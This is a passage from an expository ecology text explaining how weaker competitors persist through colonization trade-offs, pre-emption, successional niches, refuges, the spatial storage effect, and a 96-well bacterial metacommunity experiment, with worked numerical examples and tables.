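The result that the species with the higher c/m takes everything depends on assuming that colonists arrive one at a time and instantly become adults, so young plants never compete with one another. Kisdi and Geritz (2003), in *Competition–colonization trade-off between perennial plants*, restored that competition by extending Skellam's model to plants that live for several years. Adults keep their sites until they die, and each season seedlings compete for the vacant sites as they do in Skellam's model.

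Suppose 90 percent of adults of both species survive each year, and the stronger species makes 0.71 viable seeds per plant, enough to fill 90 percent of the sites when alone. Under Kisdi and Geritz's equations, the weaker species can then persist if it makes at least 1.0 seeds per plant. If it makes more than about 1.2, it occupies so many sites that the stronger species cannot recover after becoming rare. So in this case, the two species can coexist under pre-emption only if the weaker one makes between 40 and 68 percent more seeds than the stronger. Skellam's annual plants had no such upper limit because every site reopened each year.

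The stronger species is more vulnerable if its adults die much sooner than those of the weaker one. At low seed numbers, whichever species is common then keeps the other out. At somewhat higher numbers, the two can coexist, but the stronger species cannot return if it is lost. Habitat destruction may then wipe out the stronger species abruptly, with no gradual decline as a warning, and restoring the habitat to its earlier extent does not bring it back. Kisdi and Geritz doubted that a short-lived strong competitor and a long-lived weak one often coexist in this way in nature, because even a slight chance that the weaker seedling wins can make such coexistence impossible.

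### When the stronger competitor does not always win

Tilman's conclusion that an unlimited number of species can coexist has a similar weakness. In his equations, a slightly better competitor evicts its rival as surely as a vastly better one. In *Is Space Necessary?* (2000), Adler and Mosquera made the eviction rate depend on how different the two species are. They gave all species the same colonization rate and assumed that better competitors die sooner, which creates a trade-off between competition and survival.

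When even a slight competitive advantage lets a species evict another at the full rate, an unbroken range of species coexists. If species evict others as fast as they colonize empty patches, and that rate is set to 1, the community includes every death rate from 0 to 1 and fills half the patches. When small differences bring only small advantages, most of these species disappear. The poorest competitor has a death rate of zero, so on its own it eventually fills every patch. A newcomer with death rate d gains patches by eviction at a rate b(d) and loses them at a rate d. If b rises from zero and then levels off, the newcomer can increase only if the initial slope of b is above 1. Otherwise the poorest competitor keeps the whole region.

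In Adler and Mosquera's simulations, two species coexisted at slopes from 1 to about 2 and three at slopes up to about 2.8, after which the number rose rapidly. A curve whose curvature changes abruptly at zero supported many species at any slope above 1, although no field measurement could distinguish it from a smooth curve. They expected chance differences between sites and in arrival times to smooth out any such break in nature, leaving only a few species. They reached the same conclusions in a model without patches, in which seeds of different sizes compete in one mixed population, so the diversity comes from a steep competitive advantage and does not require space. The thresholds apply to species that differ in death rate and may change for species that differ in colonization, but in both cases the number of species depends on how smooth the curve is.

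Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues (2006), in *Coexistence in a metacommunity*, kept the trade-off between competition and colonization but relaxed the assumptions of certain victory and full displacement together. They found that uncertain victory makes coexistence less likely, and impossible below a minimum colonization rate.

Where colonists seldom meet an occupant, a moderate advantage in contests is too small to make up for slow colonization. In one example, the death rate m is 0.1 a year, and the colonization rates are c₁ = 0.12 for the stronger species 1 and c₂ = 0.2 for species 2. Colonists of species 1 win 70 percent of contests for occupied patches, and colonists of species 2 win 30 percent. When species 2 is common and species 1 is rare, species 2 holds half the patches. Each patch of species 1 then gains 0.06 a year from empty ground and 0.042 by eviction, and loses 0.10 to death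 and 0.03 to eviction, so species 1 dies out. It would survive if it always won. If both colonization rates triple, to 0.36 and 0.6, patches are much fuller and contests more frequent, and each species increases when rare, by about 2 percent a year for species 1 and 1.5 percent for species 2.

Partial pre-emption has a less obvious effect. Let the stronger species always win the contests that take place, but let a colonist get the chance to evict only a fraction q of the time. The weaker species then persists if

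c₂ > c₁(1 + q(c₁/m − 1))

which becomes the earlier condition c₁²/m when q = 1. The stronger species needs a condition of its own, because a weaker rival that spreads very fast leaves it few empty patches, and it may not be able to live on evictions alone. With m = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.2, the two conditions give these limits:

| Chance that a colonist can evict (q) | Weaker species needs c₂ above | Stronger species needs c₂ below |
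|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Halving the chance of eviction makes coexistence easier for this pair, but halving it again makes coexistence nearly impossible. Calcagno and colleagues called the upper bound a limit to dissimilarity, because two species can now be too different to coexist as well as too similar. Across all possible pairs, they found that pre-emption makes coexistence more likely when species are not strongly limited in their ability to colonize and the outcome of competition is uncertain. The two departures from the classic model therefore partly offset each other, as Miller and colleagues also suggest.

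Adler (2006) confirmed the effect in *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)*, with an example in which reducing the chance of eviction to a tenth raised the probability that two randomly chosen species coexist from 0.115 to 0.284. He noted that the result depends on how the species are drawn, and that a method favoring slow colonizers would reverse it. Calcagno and colleagues agreed in their rejoinder that nobody knows how colonization rates are distributed in nature. The benefit of pre-emption is therefore possible but has not been measured.

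### Growing fast on new ground

Weeds may also survive in abandoned fields mainly because they grow fast, rather than because they arrive first. Freshly disturbed ground is rich in light and nutrients, and some weak competitors grow very fast on it even when the stronger species is already present. They persist until the stronger species uses up the resources. Pacala and Rees (1998), in *Models Suggesting Field Experiments to Test Two Hypotheses Explaining Successional Diversity*, called this the successional niche. At Cedar Creek, ragweed arrives in ploughed fields before little bluestem and also outgrows it at first, but ragweed cannot survive the low nitrogen that the bluestem eventually creates. In the forests of northeastern North America, red oak overtops hemlock in bright light but dies in hemlock's shade.

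Pacala and Rees changed the patch model so that eviction takes time. When both species are present in a patch, they share it until the stronger one takes over, at a rate g. Suppose disturbance clears each patch at a rate of 0.1 a year and g is 0.4 a year, so that undisturbed sharing lasts two and a half years on average. If the stronger species' colonization rate, c₁, is 0.2, the weaker species needs a colonization rate above 0.31 to persist, compared with 0.40 when eviction is instant.

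The two explanations differ most when seeds are so abundant that both species land everywhere. In the eviction model, the weaker species then disappears, because the stronger one reaches every gap at once. With a successional niche, the weaker species keeps m/(m + g) of the patches, or 20 percent in this example, without needing a head start.

Plant counts cannot distinguish the two models, because in both the early species becomes relatively more common as disturbance increases. *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies* (Hastings, McCann and Gellner, 2025) proves that the basic eviction model can reproduce any set of abundances under any competitive ranking of the species, given suitable colonization rates. For example, if two species hold 50 and 17 percent of the patches and m is 0.1, colonization rates of 0.2 and 0.6 produce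 these figures when the more common species is the stronger competitor, and rates of 0.36 and 0.12 produce them when it is the weaker one. Hastings and colleagues noted that this seems to contradict some earlier results, including work by Jonathan Levine and Mark Rees on annual plants.

Pacala and Rees proposed two experiments to test whether an early species persists beside a late one through its colonizing advantage or its successional niche. One adds seeds of both species until seed supply no longer limits either. If the early species then nearly disappears, its colonizing advantage was keeping it alive, and if it persists, its niche was. The other experiment repeatedly removes the early species from every spot it shares with the late one. If the late species then fills nearly every spot, it was already reaching almost everywhere, and the early species must have depended mainly on its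 niche. Results in between would mean both mechanisms matter, which Pacala and Rees expected to be common. Adding seeds may even make the early species relatively more abundant if too few of its seeds had been reaching the rare fresh gaps, a result the eviction model cannot produce.

The extinction debt from habitat loss follows from the colonization advantage. In a pure successional niche, losing some habitat causes no extinctions, because seeds are so abundant that they reach every remaining patch. Pacala and Rees guessed that small disturbances, such as the fall of a single tree, mostly favor the successional niche, because seeds or seedlings of the stronger species are usually already there. Landslides, severe fires and temporary farming destroy those seeds and give fast colonizers a better chance.

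### When moving far is a handicap

All these models treat the ability to spread as an advantage, but near the edge of a habitat it can be a disadvantage, because offspring that travel far may land in the sea or on bare rock. Rynne, Birtles and colleagues (2023), in *Complex patch geometry promotes species coexistence through a reverse competition–colonization trade-off*, modeled species that spread at random within one continuous habitat and die if they cross its boundary. Two species could coexist when the stronger competitor also moved more. The stronger species dominated the interior, and the weaker one became more abundant near the edges, though it never excluded its rival from any spot. The species did not coexist in the classic arrangement, where the weaker competitor moves more. A difference in movement alone was not enough either, because when the species were equal competitors, the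 one that moved less took over the whole habitat.

Rynne and colleagues then simulated random sets of four species on the outlines of the 100 largest islands of the Kimberley archipelago in Western Australia. More species survived on islands with large-scale irregularities such as peninsulas and inlets (a correlation of 0.76), but fine jaggedness of the coastline did not help (−0.27). Only the island shapes were real, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does. The mechanism would suit organisms whose young drift passively, such as plants with wind-blown seeds, better than animals that turn back at the shore.

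### Stabilizing coexistence or only slowing exclusion

Ecologists distinguish stabilizing mechanisms, which let a rare species recover, from equalizing mechanisms, which reduce the difference in overall performance between species. An equalizing mechanism alone slows exclusion but does not prevent it. Authors disagree about which kind of mechanism the competition–colonization trade-off is. *Generalizing clusters of similar species as a signature of coexistence under competition* treats it as stabilizing because competition in the model is stronger between more similar species. *Colonization–persistence trade-offs in natural bacterial communities* classes trade-offs between life-history traits as generally equalizing.

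Both can be right because they concern different models. In the eviction example with c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.6, the weaker species settles at a sixth of the patches. If an accident halves that share, each remaining patch seeds 0.25 new ones a year and is lost at a rate of 0.20, so the species recovers. If its share doubles, it declines. Under pre-emption, a trade-off between colonizing fast and living long does much less to keep both species present. A species with c = 0.2 and m = 0.1 and another with c = 0.6 and m = 0.3 have the same c/m. Together they fill half the patches, which they can divide in any proportion. After an accident neither returns to its former share, and chance eventually eliminates one of them.

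The scale of observation also matters. In the eviction model, an ecologist who watched a single patch would report exclusion, because the stabilizing recovery happens across the region. Even at that scale it is easy to miss, because both species replace themselves exactly at equilibrium. *Ecological Equivalence* shows by simulation that a dominant competitor and a fugitive can then fluctuate much as two identical species would, and only a recovery from rarity distinguishes the two cases. In a small study area, colonists from outside can produce the same recovery, as the raider ants' other hosts do, though nothing in the area itself would sustain it.

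### What a weaker competitor needs to live by moving

A species that loses its contests can persist beside the winner by colonizing only if all of these hold:

- Patches keep opening, because the stronger species' populations die or something clears them, and the stronger species is slow to refill them.
- The weaker species spreads faster by a wide enough margin, which is c₂ > c₁²/m if eviction is instant and certain, and usually less if eviction is slow or rare.
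- The stronger species can still gain patches through its strength, by evicting adults or by winning vacant sites as seedlings. Otherwise the species with the higher c/m takes everything.
- Better competitors really are poorer colonizers, and even a modest competitive edge wins most contests.
- Enough offspring land on usable ground, and the region has enough connected patches that local losses do not add up to a regional one.

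## Refuges and the spatial storage effect: habitats where the stronger competitor does worse

A species with a refuge can persist even if its stronger competitor never loses a patch, whereas a species that survives by colonizing faster needs the stronger competitor's populations to keep dying. A refuge is complete if the stronger species never enters it, and partial if the stronger species lives there too but does worse than elsewhere.

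### Outgrowing the losses at the edge

Even in a refuge that stronger competitors never enter, a population has to replace the individuals that leave. Suppose a small population would grow at a rate r a year before these losses, and a fraction e of it leaves each year and dies among the stronger competitors. It increases only if r exceeds e. With r = 0.04 and e = 0.03, it grows by about 1 percent a year. If its growth rate falls linearly as the refuge fills, the population settles at 1 − e/r of what the refuge could hold if none left, or a quarter in this example. With e = 0.05, it dies out.

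A smaller refuge has a larger e, because a larger share of its population lives near the border. Skellam worked out the relation in the same 1951 paper as his two annual plants, and Kierstead and Slobodkin found it independently. *Extinction dynamics of a discrete population in an oasis* (Berti, Cencini and colleagues, 2015) sets out the argument. Individuals wander at random in a strip of habitat of length L, with lethal ground beyond both ends. A diffusion coefficient D measures how fast they spread. If D is 4 km² a year, an individual typically ends up about 3 km from its starting point after one year and 9 km after ten.

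In such a strip, wandering drains a small population at a rate of π²D/L². This is the e of the simpler model, so the population grows only if r is larger, which means that the strip must be longer than

L = π√(D/r)

With D = 4 km² a year and r = 0.04 a year, the critical length is about 31 km. A 60 km strip loses 1.1 percent of its population a year over the border, so the population still grows. A 20 km strip loses 9.9 percent, so the population shrinks by about 6 percent a year. A square refuge with lethal ground on all four sides needs sides of 44 km. For a species to survive in a strip half the critical length, r would have to be four times as high or D a quarter as high.

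Near the critical length, small changes can determine whether a population survives. In a worked example in *Population growth and persistence in a heterogeneous environment* (2008), a population grows without limit when the diffusion coefficient is 3.2 and goes extinct when it is 3.3. *The Critical Patch Size Problem in Random Graphs* (2026) proves that a threshold also exists in habitats that are networks of sites. In large random networks with many lethal sites, a sharp minimum size separates survival from extinction with high probability.

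A refuge can be smaller if animals that stray outside survive for a while, because some wander back. *Critical habitat size of organisms diffusing with stochastic resetting* (Menon, de Castro and Anteneodo, 2025) gives a formula for this case. If animals outside die at 4 percent a year, the same rate at which they multiply inside, the critical length is about 16 km, compared with 31 km when the surrounding ground is immediately lethal.

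Menon and colleagues mainly studied animals that return from time to time to a fixed spot, such as a den or a watering hole. If the spot is at the center of the strip and each animal returns every two and a half years on average, a 20 km strip is enough, even with lethal borders. But if the spot is 10 km from the center and each animal returns once in 25 years, the critical length rises to about 35 km, because each return takes the animal closer to a border. Very frequent returns to the same off-center spot would reduce the critical length again. Returning home therefore shrinks the refuge a population needs only if home is well inside the refuge or the animals seldom stray far from home.

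### Small populations and bad luck

These formulas leave out chance, which can wipe out a small population even where its expected growth is positive. If each female bears a daughter at a rate of 0.50 a year and dies at a rate of 0.46, r is again 0.04, but the line of a single founding female has a 92 percent chance of dying out, even in unlimited habitat. For ten founding females, the chance that every line dies out is 0.92¹⁰, or 43 percent, and for fifty it is below 2 percent.

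A refuge also limits population size, so chance can always eliminate the population inside it. Berti and colleagues simulated this with 400 particles, each either an organism or a unit of food that could become one. Scaled to the example above, their simulations compared a strip of 40 km with one of 31.5 km, just over the critical length. In the longer strip, all 1,000 simulated populations survived until the simulation ended. In the shorter one, populations soon began to die out and the share still alive fell exponentially, although the formula predicts that they persist.

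The surviving populations in the shorter strip were also larger than the formula predicts. Berti and colleagues attribute this to counting only the survivors, since populations that had shrunk were more likely to have died out. A naturalist who judged small refuges by the ones still inhabited would overestimate how well they support their inhabitants.

An isolated refuge cannot recover from such an accident. If colonists can arrive from elsewhere, an extinction is temporary, and the refuge becomes one of many connected patches.

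### Sources and sinks

Ecologists call a place where a population more than replaces itself a source, and a place where it fails to replace itself a sink. Emigrants from a source can keep a sink occupied indefinitely. Snyder and Chesson (2004) point out in *How the Spatial Scales of Dispersal, Competition, and Environmental Heterogeneity Interact* that a species in a classically defined sink declines even without competitors, but they use the word more loosely, for any place where the species declines.

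Suppose a species multiplies by 1.3 a year in one valley (the source) and by 0.6 in the next (the sink). If a tenth of the offspring from each valley settle in the other, the population grows by 18 percent a year, and about a sixth of it lives in the sink. If offspring are equally likely to settle in either valley, the population multiplies by (1.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.95 a year and dies out, because the source loses too many offspring to the sink. In the first case, a survey would find the species in both valleys, but only the source is a refuge, and destroying it would eliminate the species from both.

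The stronger competitor's movements matter as well. Snyder and Chesson describe a two-patch model by Stephen Pacala and Jonathan Roughgarden in which the first patch can support more of either species. The established competitor moves from the first patch to the second, which reduces crowding in the first and increases it in the second. In one case, this lets a newcomer survive in the first patch. In another, the newcomer could live in both patches without this inflow, which can turn the second into a sink for it. The newcomer then persists only if enough of its offspring stay in the first patch.

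A refuge scattered among other habitats must also make up enough of the region to sustain the species that depends on it. Shurin, Amarasekare and colleagues (2004), in *Alternative stable states and regional community structure*, modeled a region with three kinds of patch that all exchange colonists. Species 1 evicts species 2 in the first kind, species 2 evicts species 1 in the second, and in the third whoever arrives first stays. Suppose the first kind makes up half the region, both species colonize at a rate of 0.4, and local populations die out at a rate of 0.1. Under their formula, species 2 persists if the second kind makes up more than 12.5 percent of the region.

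If species 2 colonizes at a rate of only 0.2, it needs a refuge covering about 46 percent of the region to persist. With 40 percent, each of its patches sends out 0.2 colonists a year, of which 0.08 land in the refuge, and is lost at a rate of 0.1 a year. Too few colonists succeed elsewhere to make up the difference, so species 2 disappears from the whole region, even though it wins every contest in the refuge.

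A refuge outside the region can be more reliable. In the earlier example of pre-emption, a species with a colonization rate of 0.2 vanished when competing with one whose rate was 0.6. In a version by Shurin and colleagues, colonists of both species arrive steadily from a mainland. With the same colonization rates, the slower species then keeps 22 percent of the patches and the faster one 67 percent. Their model assumes that events in the region never reduce the mainland populations, which they consider unrealistic for many systems.

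Species can also make places favorable to themselves. Grasses, for example, burn easily and recover quickly, which keeps out shrubs. Shurin and colleagues tested whether this kind of effect protects the weaker species. In their model, after a species disappears from a patch, only that species can recolonize it for a while. This effect never let two species coexist. When the two were very different, one always won, and when they were similar, whichever started out common enough took over the whole region.

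### A lottery in two habitats

In a partial refuge, both species are present everywhere, and the weaker one can persist if its gains in its better places outweigh its losses in the others. Ecologists often study this with the lottery model, which Snyder and Chesson (2003) explain in *Local dispersal can facilitate coexistence in the presence of permanent spatial heterogeneity*. Each site holds one annual plant, whose death frees the site for the next generation. A species' chance of winning a site is proportional to the number of its seeds there multiplied by its success in that kind of place, which might reflect how well the seeds germinate.

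Suppose a region consists of equal areas of habitats A and B, both species make the same number of seeds, and all seeds spread evenly over the region. When species 2 is rare, species 1 holds nearly every site and only replaces itself. The ratio of a species 2 seed's success to that of a species 1 seed then measures how well the species 2 seed does.

| | Habitat A | Habitat B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
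| Success of species 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Success of species 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Growth factor of species 2 when rare | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/2 = 2 | 1.125 |
| Growth factor of species 1 when rare | 4/1 = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2.25 |

Species 2 has lower average success, but it grows by 12.5 percent a generation when rare. Species 1 also increases when rare, so the two coexist stably. Under the lottery rule, species 2 settles at one sixth of all sites, with 5 percent of habitat A and 29 percent of habitat B. Species 1 outnumbers it even in B, where a seed of species 2 is twice as likely to win a site as a seed of species 1, so a census may not reveal a partial refuge.

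This arrangement can fail if B is too small or if species 1 improves there. If B covers a share b of the region, species 2 grows by a factor of 0.25(1 − b) + 2b, which exceeds 1 only if b is above about 43 percent. If B covers half the region and species 1 raises its success there from 2 to 4, the factor for species 2 falls to (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. Any success above about 2.3 eliminates species 2, even though its seeds would still win in B nearly twice as often as those of species 1.

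By contrast, improvements by species 1 in habitat A do species 2 little harm. If species 1 doubles its success there from 4 to 8, species 2 still grows by 6 percent a generation. Species 2's growth factor stays above 1 however much species 1 improves in A, because habitat B alone contributes 2/2 = 1 to the average. A weaker competitor with a partial refuge is therefore in more danger from a rival's modest improvement inside the refuge than from even an enormous one outside it.

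### Chesson's general account

Chesson's *General theory of competitive coexistence in spatially-varying environments* (2000) developed the theory that explains such cases and named the main effect the spatial storage effect. The University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* lists three ingredients, the first of which is that the species must respond differently to places, as the two plants do to A and B.

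The second ingredient is that an established species suffers the most competition where it is favored. Its numbers or its demands build up in its best places, while a rare species can exploit its own best places without causing much crowding there. If a good site only lets a plant make more seeds, and the seeds scatter over the whole region, the good site becomes no more crowded than a bad one. Snyder and Chesson use this to explain why an earlier model by Muko and Iwasa allowed coexistence when death rates varied between places but not when seed production did. If seeds stay nearby, good sites do become more crowded, and variation in seed production can also help species coexist.

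The third ingredient, buffering, means that losses in bad places do not cancel gains in good ones. In the lottery, species 2 loses three quarters of its numbers in A and doubles them in B, so its average growth factor over the two is above 1. If the whole region were like A one year and like B the next, the factors would multiply, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and species 2 would halve every two years. To persist when conditions vary between years, a species needs a life stage that survives the bad ones, such as long-lived adults or dormant seeds. When conditions vary across space, it is enough for offspring to spread over different places. Chesson expected the spatial effect to arise more often than the temporal one.

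His theory divides the growth of a rare species into parts. In the notation of Snyder and Chesson,

λᵢ ≈ λᵢ′ + ΔI − ΔN + Δκ

λᵢ is the factor by which species i, when rare, multiplies per generation over the whole region, and it must exceed 1 for the species to increase. The first term, λᵢ′, is the growth factor without any effect of spatial variation. ΔI is the storage effect, ΔN the nonlinear competitive variance and Δκ the growth–density covariance.

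In the lottery model, with equal seed numbers and everything measured relative to its average, the storage effect is

ΔI = Cov(Eᵣ, Cᵣ) − Cov(Eᵢ, Cᵢ)

where E is success, C is competition, r marks the established species and i the rare one. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high in the same places and negative if one is high where the other is low. When species 1 is established, its success is a third above average in A and a third below in B, and so is the competition it creates. Their covariance is 0.11. The success of species 2 is 60 percent below average in A and 60 percent above in B, which gives a covariance of −0.20 with the same competition. The storage effect is therefore 0.11 + 0.20 = 0.31.

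Without spatial variation, species 2 would multiply by 2.5/3 = 0.83 and disappear. Adding 0.31 gives 1.14, close to the exact 1.125. The two remaining terms are zero because both species face the same competition at every site and the seeds spread evenly. The small gap arises because the theory assumes small differences between sites, and the differences here are large.

In the 2003 paper, the storage effect equals half the variance, across places, of the difference between the logarithms of the two species' success. If species 2 did 10 percent worse than species 1 everywhere, this difference would be constant and the storage effect would be zero, however much the places varied. The storage effect also has the same value whichever species is rare, so it helps both recover, whereas a difference in average performance helps one as much as it hurts the other. The storage effect is therefore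 a stabilizing mechanism and not only an equalizing one.

Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, warn against reading too much into the separate terms, because users of the theory choose which quantities count as environment and which as competition. Defining them differently can turn the storage effect into another covariance without changing the total growth rate. The approach also works best when a single factor limits all the species. With several limiting factors, it needs another term for differences between species that do not depend on variation, such as eating different foods. Barabás and colleagues knew of only one study that had measured the spatial storage effect by Chesson's method, although hundreds of papers cite the article that introduced it.

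### Piling up in the best places

So far, the seeds of both species have spread evenly over the region. If offspring stay near their parents, a rare species can accumulate where it grows best. Growth–density covariance measures this. A species' growth over the whole region is the average of its growth in each place, weighted by how much of the population lives there. Snyder and Chesson write it as

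λ = (average of local λ) + Cov(local λ, ν)

where ν is the density of the species in a place relative to its average density. The covariance is zero if the species is equally common everywhere, and positive if it is most common where it grows fastest.

In the two-habitat example, a success of 3 for species 1 in B is enough to eliminate species 2 when seeds spread evenly. The local growth factors of species 2 are 0.25 in A and 1.33 in B, which average 0.79. If only a tenth of its seeds cross between habitats each generation, 88 percent of them fall in B after a few generations, and the weighted average is 0.12 × 0.25 + 0.88 × 1.33 = 1.20. The covariance has added 0.41, so species 2 grows by 20 percent a generation. It persists as long as no more than about 27 percent of its seeds cross.

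Another mechanism, nonlinear competitive variance, comes from the curved response of growth to competition. In the lottery model, growth is proportional to one divided by competition, so a drop in competition raises growth more than an equal rise lowers it. A species that faces competition of 2 everywhere grows at a rate of 1/2. If it faces 1 in half the places and 3 in the other half, its average growth rate is (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.67. The rare species gains if competition varies more for it than for the established one, which makes ΔN, the variance for the established species minus that for the rare one, negative. This can happen when established plants compete with each other over long distances but affect the rare species only close by. Snyder and Chesson knew of no study in which this effect had contributed significantly to coexistence across space.

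To show how the terms combine, they imagined two annual plants with deep, narrow roots. One, like a dandelion, has winged seeds that travel far and prefers sandy soil. The other, like a lupine, has heavy seeds that fall close to the parent and prefers clay. An insect that eats only the lupine ranges widely, so a dense stand of lupines harms other lupines at a distance. When the dandelion-like plant is rare, it benefits from the storage effect and from the uneven competition that the lupines create, but its seeds fly too far to build up on sand. When the lupine-like plant is rare, it benefits from the storage effect and from its seeds staying on clay. Two species can thus coexist even though different mechanisms help each recover.

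### When staying close to home helps

Snyder and Chesson (2003) found that short dispersal helps only if the favorable areas last for many generations, differ between the species, and are large compared with the distance that offspring travel. In their approximation, each pattern of variation in the landscape contributes to growth–density covariance with a weight that depends on its wavelength, the distance from one good area to the next. The weight is about 4 when the wavelength is ten times the typical dispersal distance, and about 19 when it is twenty times. When good areas are much closer together, the benefit nearly disappears because most offspring leave the area that suited their parents.

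Only the variance of the dispersal distance matters in this calculation, so an occasional seed that travels very far makes little difference. In one example, the established species makes twice as many seeds as the rare one, and the ratio of their success in capturing sites varies between about 2.7 and 1/2.7 across the landscape. The species can coexist if dispersal is short enough, but not if seeds land everywhere.

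Where favorable places are short-lived, such as puddles or carcasses, the opposite advice applies. Comins and Noble had found that species coexist only if offspring travel much farther than the distance over which conditions vary. Snyder and Chesson attribute the disagreement to Comins and Noble's model, in which conditions change at random everywhere, so a place's current quality doesn't help predict its later quality. Offspring then do better by scattering widely, so that a few reach a new good place.

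Refuges and the competition–colonization trade-off favor different dispersal distances. In a landscape that never changes, there are no new gaps to fill, and dispersing far only takes offspring out of their best habitat. A weaker competitor that relies on both refuges and colonization has to divide its offspring between staying and leaving. Snyder and Chesson suggest that where conditions change at a moderate pace, the best strategy may be to keep most offspring close and send a few far away.

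Their 2004 paper adds the distance over which plants compete. If the two species prefer different places, the rare one does best when the established one harms only its close neighbors. Otherwise, dense plants on the clay also compete with the rare plants on the sand next to it. If both prefer the same places, the rare species does better when the established one competes over a wide area, because the rare plants then face an average of the crowding across that area, while the established plants face mainly the crowding around themselves. The species can then coexist even if they respond identically to the environment. In either case, the storage effect is stronger if the established species' seeds fall close by, since this concentrates its population where it is already crowded.

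All these mechanisms are strongest when the environment varies over intermediate distances. If soil changes every few centimeters, each plant's roots and seeds spread across good and bad patches, which averages out the differences. If soil changes only over very long distances, established plants in a good area compete mainly with others in equally good conditions, so their density follows the environment less closely.

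### Moving away from the competitor

The models above treat movement as random. In *Nonlinear competition avoidance favors coexistence in microbial populations*, Mattei, Soriano-Paños and Arenas (2026) let a species move away when its competitor becomes dense. Some bacteria might do this by sensing chemicals that other cells release. The places in this model are identical, and the weaker species finds safety only by leaving in time.

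The model starts with two connected patches, with a few cells of both species in the first and none in the second. In one example, a competitor slows a species' growth more than a member of its own species does, 1.54 times as much for the weaker species and 1.1 times as much for the stronger, so one species would eliminate the other in a single patch. Each species starts to move out when its competitor's density, multiplied by the competitor's relative effect on its growth, passes a threshold.

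With a threshold of 0.12, both species flee early, and the stronger one takes both patches. With 0.8, only the weaker one flees, and both persist because it fills the second patch while the stronger one stays in the first. With 1.8, neither flees, because even a full patch of the stronger species exerts a pressure of only 1.54, and the weaker species dies out where it started. Coexistence thus requires the weaker species to be sensitive enough to leave, but the stronger one not to be so sensitive that it follows.

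The response must also be abrupt, because coexistence is impossible in this model if movement increases in proportion to the competitor's density. Random movement also weakens the effect by carrying the stronger species into the weaker one's patch, and enough of it destroys the effect. On square grids of up to 51 by 51 patches, coexistence became possible over a wider range of thresholds as the grid grew. The species sometimes settled in alternating rings, a pattern other researchers have seen in experiments with bacteria. With a threshold of about 1 or more, the weaker species could end up with more cells and more ground than its rival, because it fled early and filled the distant patches first.

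Arriving first protects the weaker species in its new patch. Because its effect on the stronger species is 1.1, which is above 1, a few newcomers of the stronger species cannot grow in a patch that it has filled. If the effect were 0.9, they would grow there at a tenth of their maximum rate, and even a little random movement would eventually bring in enough of them to retake the patch. Mattei and colleagues studied only the case in which each species can keep the other out. Against a competitor that can invade occupied ground, moving away only delays the weaker species' exclusion unless it keeps finding empty patches or reaches a place where its rival does worse.

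## Laboratory experiments with competing microbes

In the patch models, a few rates determine whether fast colonization saves a weaker competitor. Ecologists can rarely set those rates in a forest or a meadow, but they can with microbes. The dozens of wells in a plastic plate serve as identical patches, the experimenter moves cells between them with a pipette, and a population fills a well overnight. Gause's tubes showed exclusion at a single site, but testing a patch model requires many sites and a rule for moving between them.

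### Two bacteria in 96 wells

In 2012, Livingston, Matias and colleagues reported the first experiment to implement the whole theory in a controlled landscape, in *Competition-colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities*. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. The stronger competitor came from soil in Montpellier, and the weaker was a laboratory strain with a gene that turns its colonies blue on a special medium. In their supplementary data, the weaker strain disappeared within a day in 99 percent of the 1,344 wells that both strains shared, and within two days in the rest. The stronger strain thus displaced the weaker one almost instantly, as the basic eviction model assumes.

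Livingston and colleagues used a plate of 96 wells as each landscape and started each strain in half of the wells. After 24 hours they measured how cloudy each well was to determine which strain held it, because the stronger strain grows denser. They then mixed both strains in proportion to their numbers on the plate, diluted the mixture, and put a small dose into every well of a new plate with fresh food. They discarded the old plate, so every patch emptied daily and a strain survived only by seeding enough wells on the next plate. They ran 14 combinations of dilutions on three plates each, 4,032 wells in all, for up to ten transfers.

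Diluting the strains separately let them choose each strain's colonization rate. Let λ be the average number of cells that each new well would receive if the strain had held every well on the old plate. Cells land at random, so a strain with occupancy p misses a given well with probability e^(−λp). The occupancies on the next plate are

p₁′ = 1 − e^(−λ₁p₁)

p₂′ = (1 − p₁′)(1 − e^(−λ₂p₂))

The stronger strain persists if λ₁ is above 1, so that when the strain is rare, each well it holds seeds more than one other. The weaker strain needs λ₂ above 1/(1 − p₁), because it keeps only the wells that the stronger one misses. The table applies these conditions to six of the treatments, with λ calculated from the reported cell counts and dilutions.

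| Stronger strain, cells per well (λ₁) | Weaker strain, cells per well (λ₂) | Predicted share of wells, stronger / weaker | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 / 0 | Both died out |
| 16 | 16 | 100% / 0 | Weaker strain died out |
| 5.2 | 16 | 99% / 0 | Weaker strain died out |
| 2.0 | 51 | 81% / 19% | Both persisted |
| 1.7 | 16 | 68% / 32% | Varied from plate to plate |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0 / 100% | Stronger strain died out |

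Coexistence required the trade-off. When both strains seeded equally, the weaker one never lasted. Even a threefold seeding advantage was not enough when the stronger strain seeded 5.2 cells per well, because so few wells stayed open that the weaker strain would have needed about 170 cells per well to persist. When the researchers diluted the stronger strain below the one cell per well it needed to replace itself, it disappeared. In the model, it would have died out even without the weaker strain.

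The strains did not naturally have this trade-off. The stronger one makes about nine times as many cells per well, so without intervention it would also have been the better colonizer. The researchers had to dilute it nine times more than its rival just to make the two equal at colonizing. They describe their experiment as implementing the mechanism, not testing what underlies it.

The results matched the model closely except where it predicted coexistence. Of the 12 plates in which both strains were predicted to persist, six lost one, the weaker strain in four and the stronger in two. Simulations showed that the small number of wells and chance in where cells landed could not fully explain these losses. The researchers blamed day-to-day variation in seeding, caused by errors in estimating densities and in diluting. A strain that seeds 1.7 cells per well stops replacing itself if seeding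 falls 40 percent short, so the strains could coexist, but with little margin for such errors.

Still, this is better evidence than field abundances that match the model. Hastings and colleagues proved that the eviction model can reproduce any abundances if the colonization rates are free to vary. Livingston and colleagues fixed the rates beforehand, so the model could have failed.

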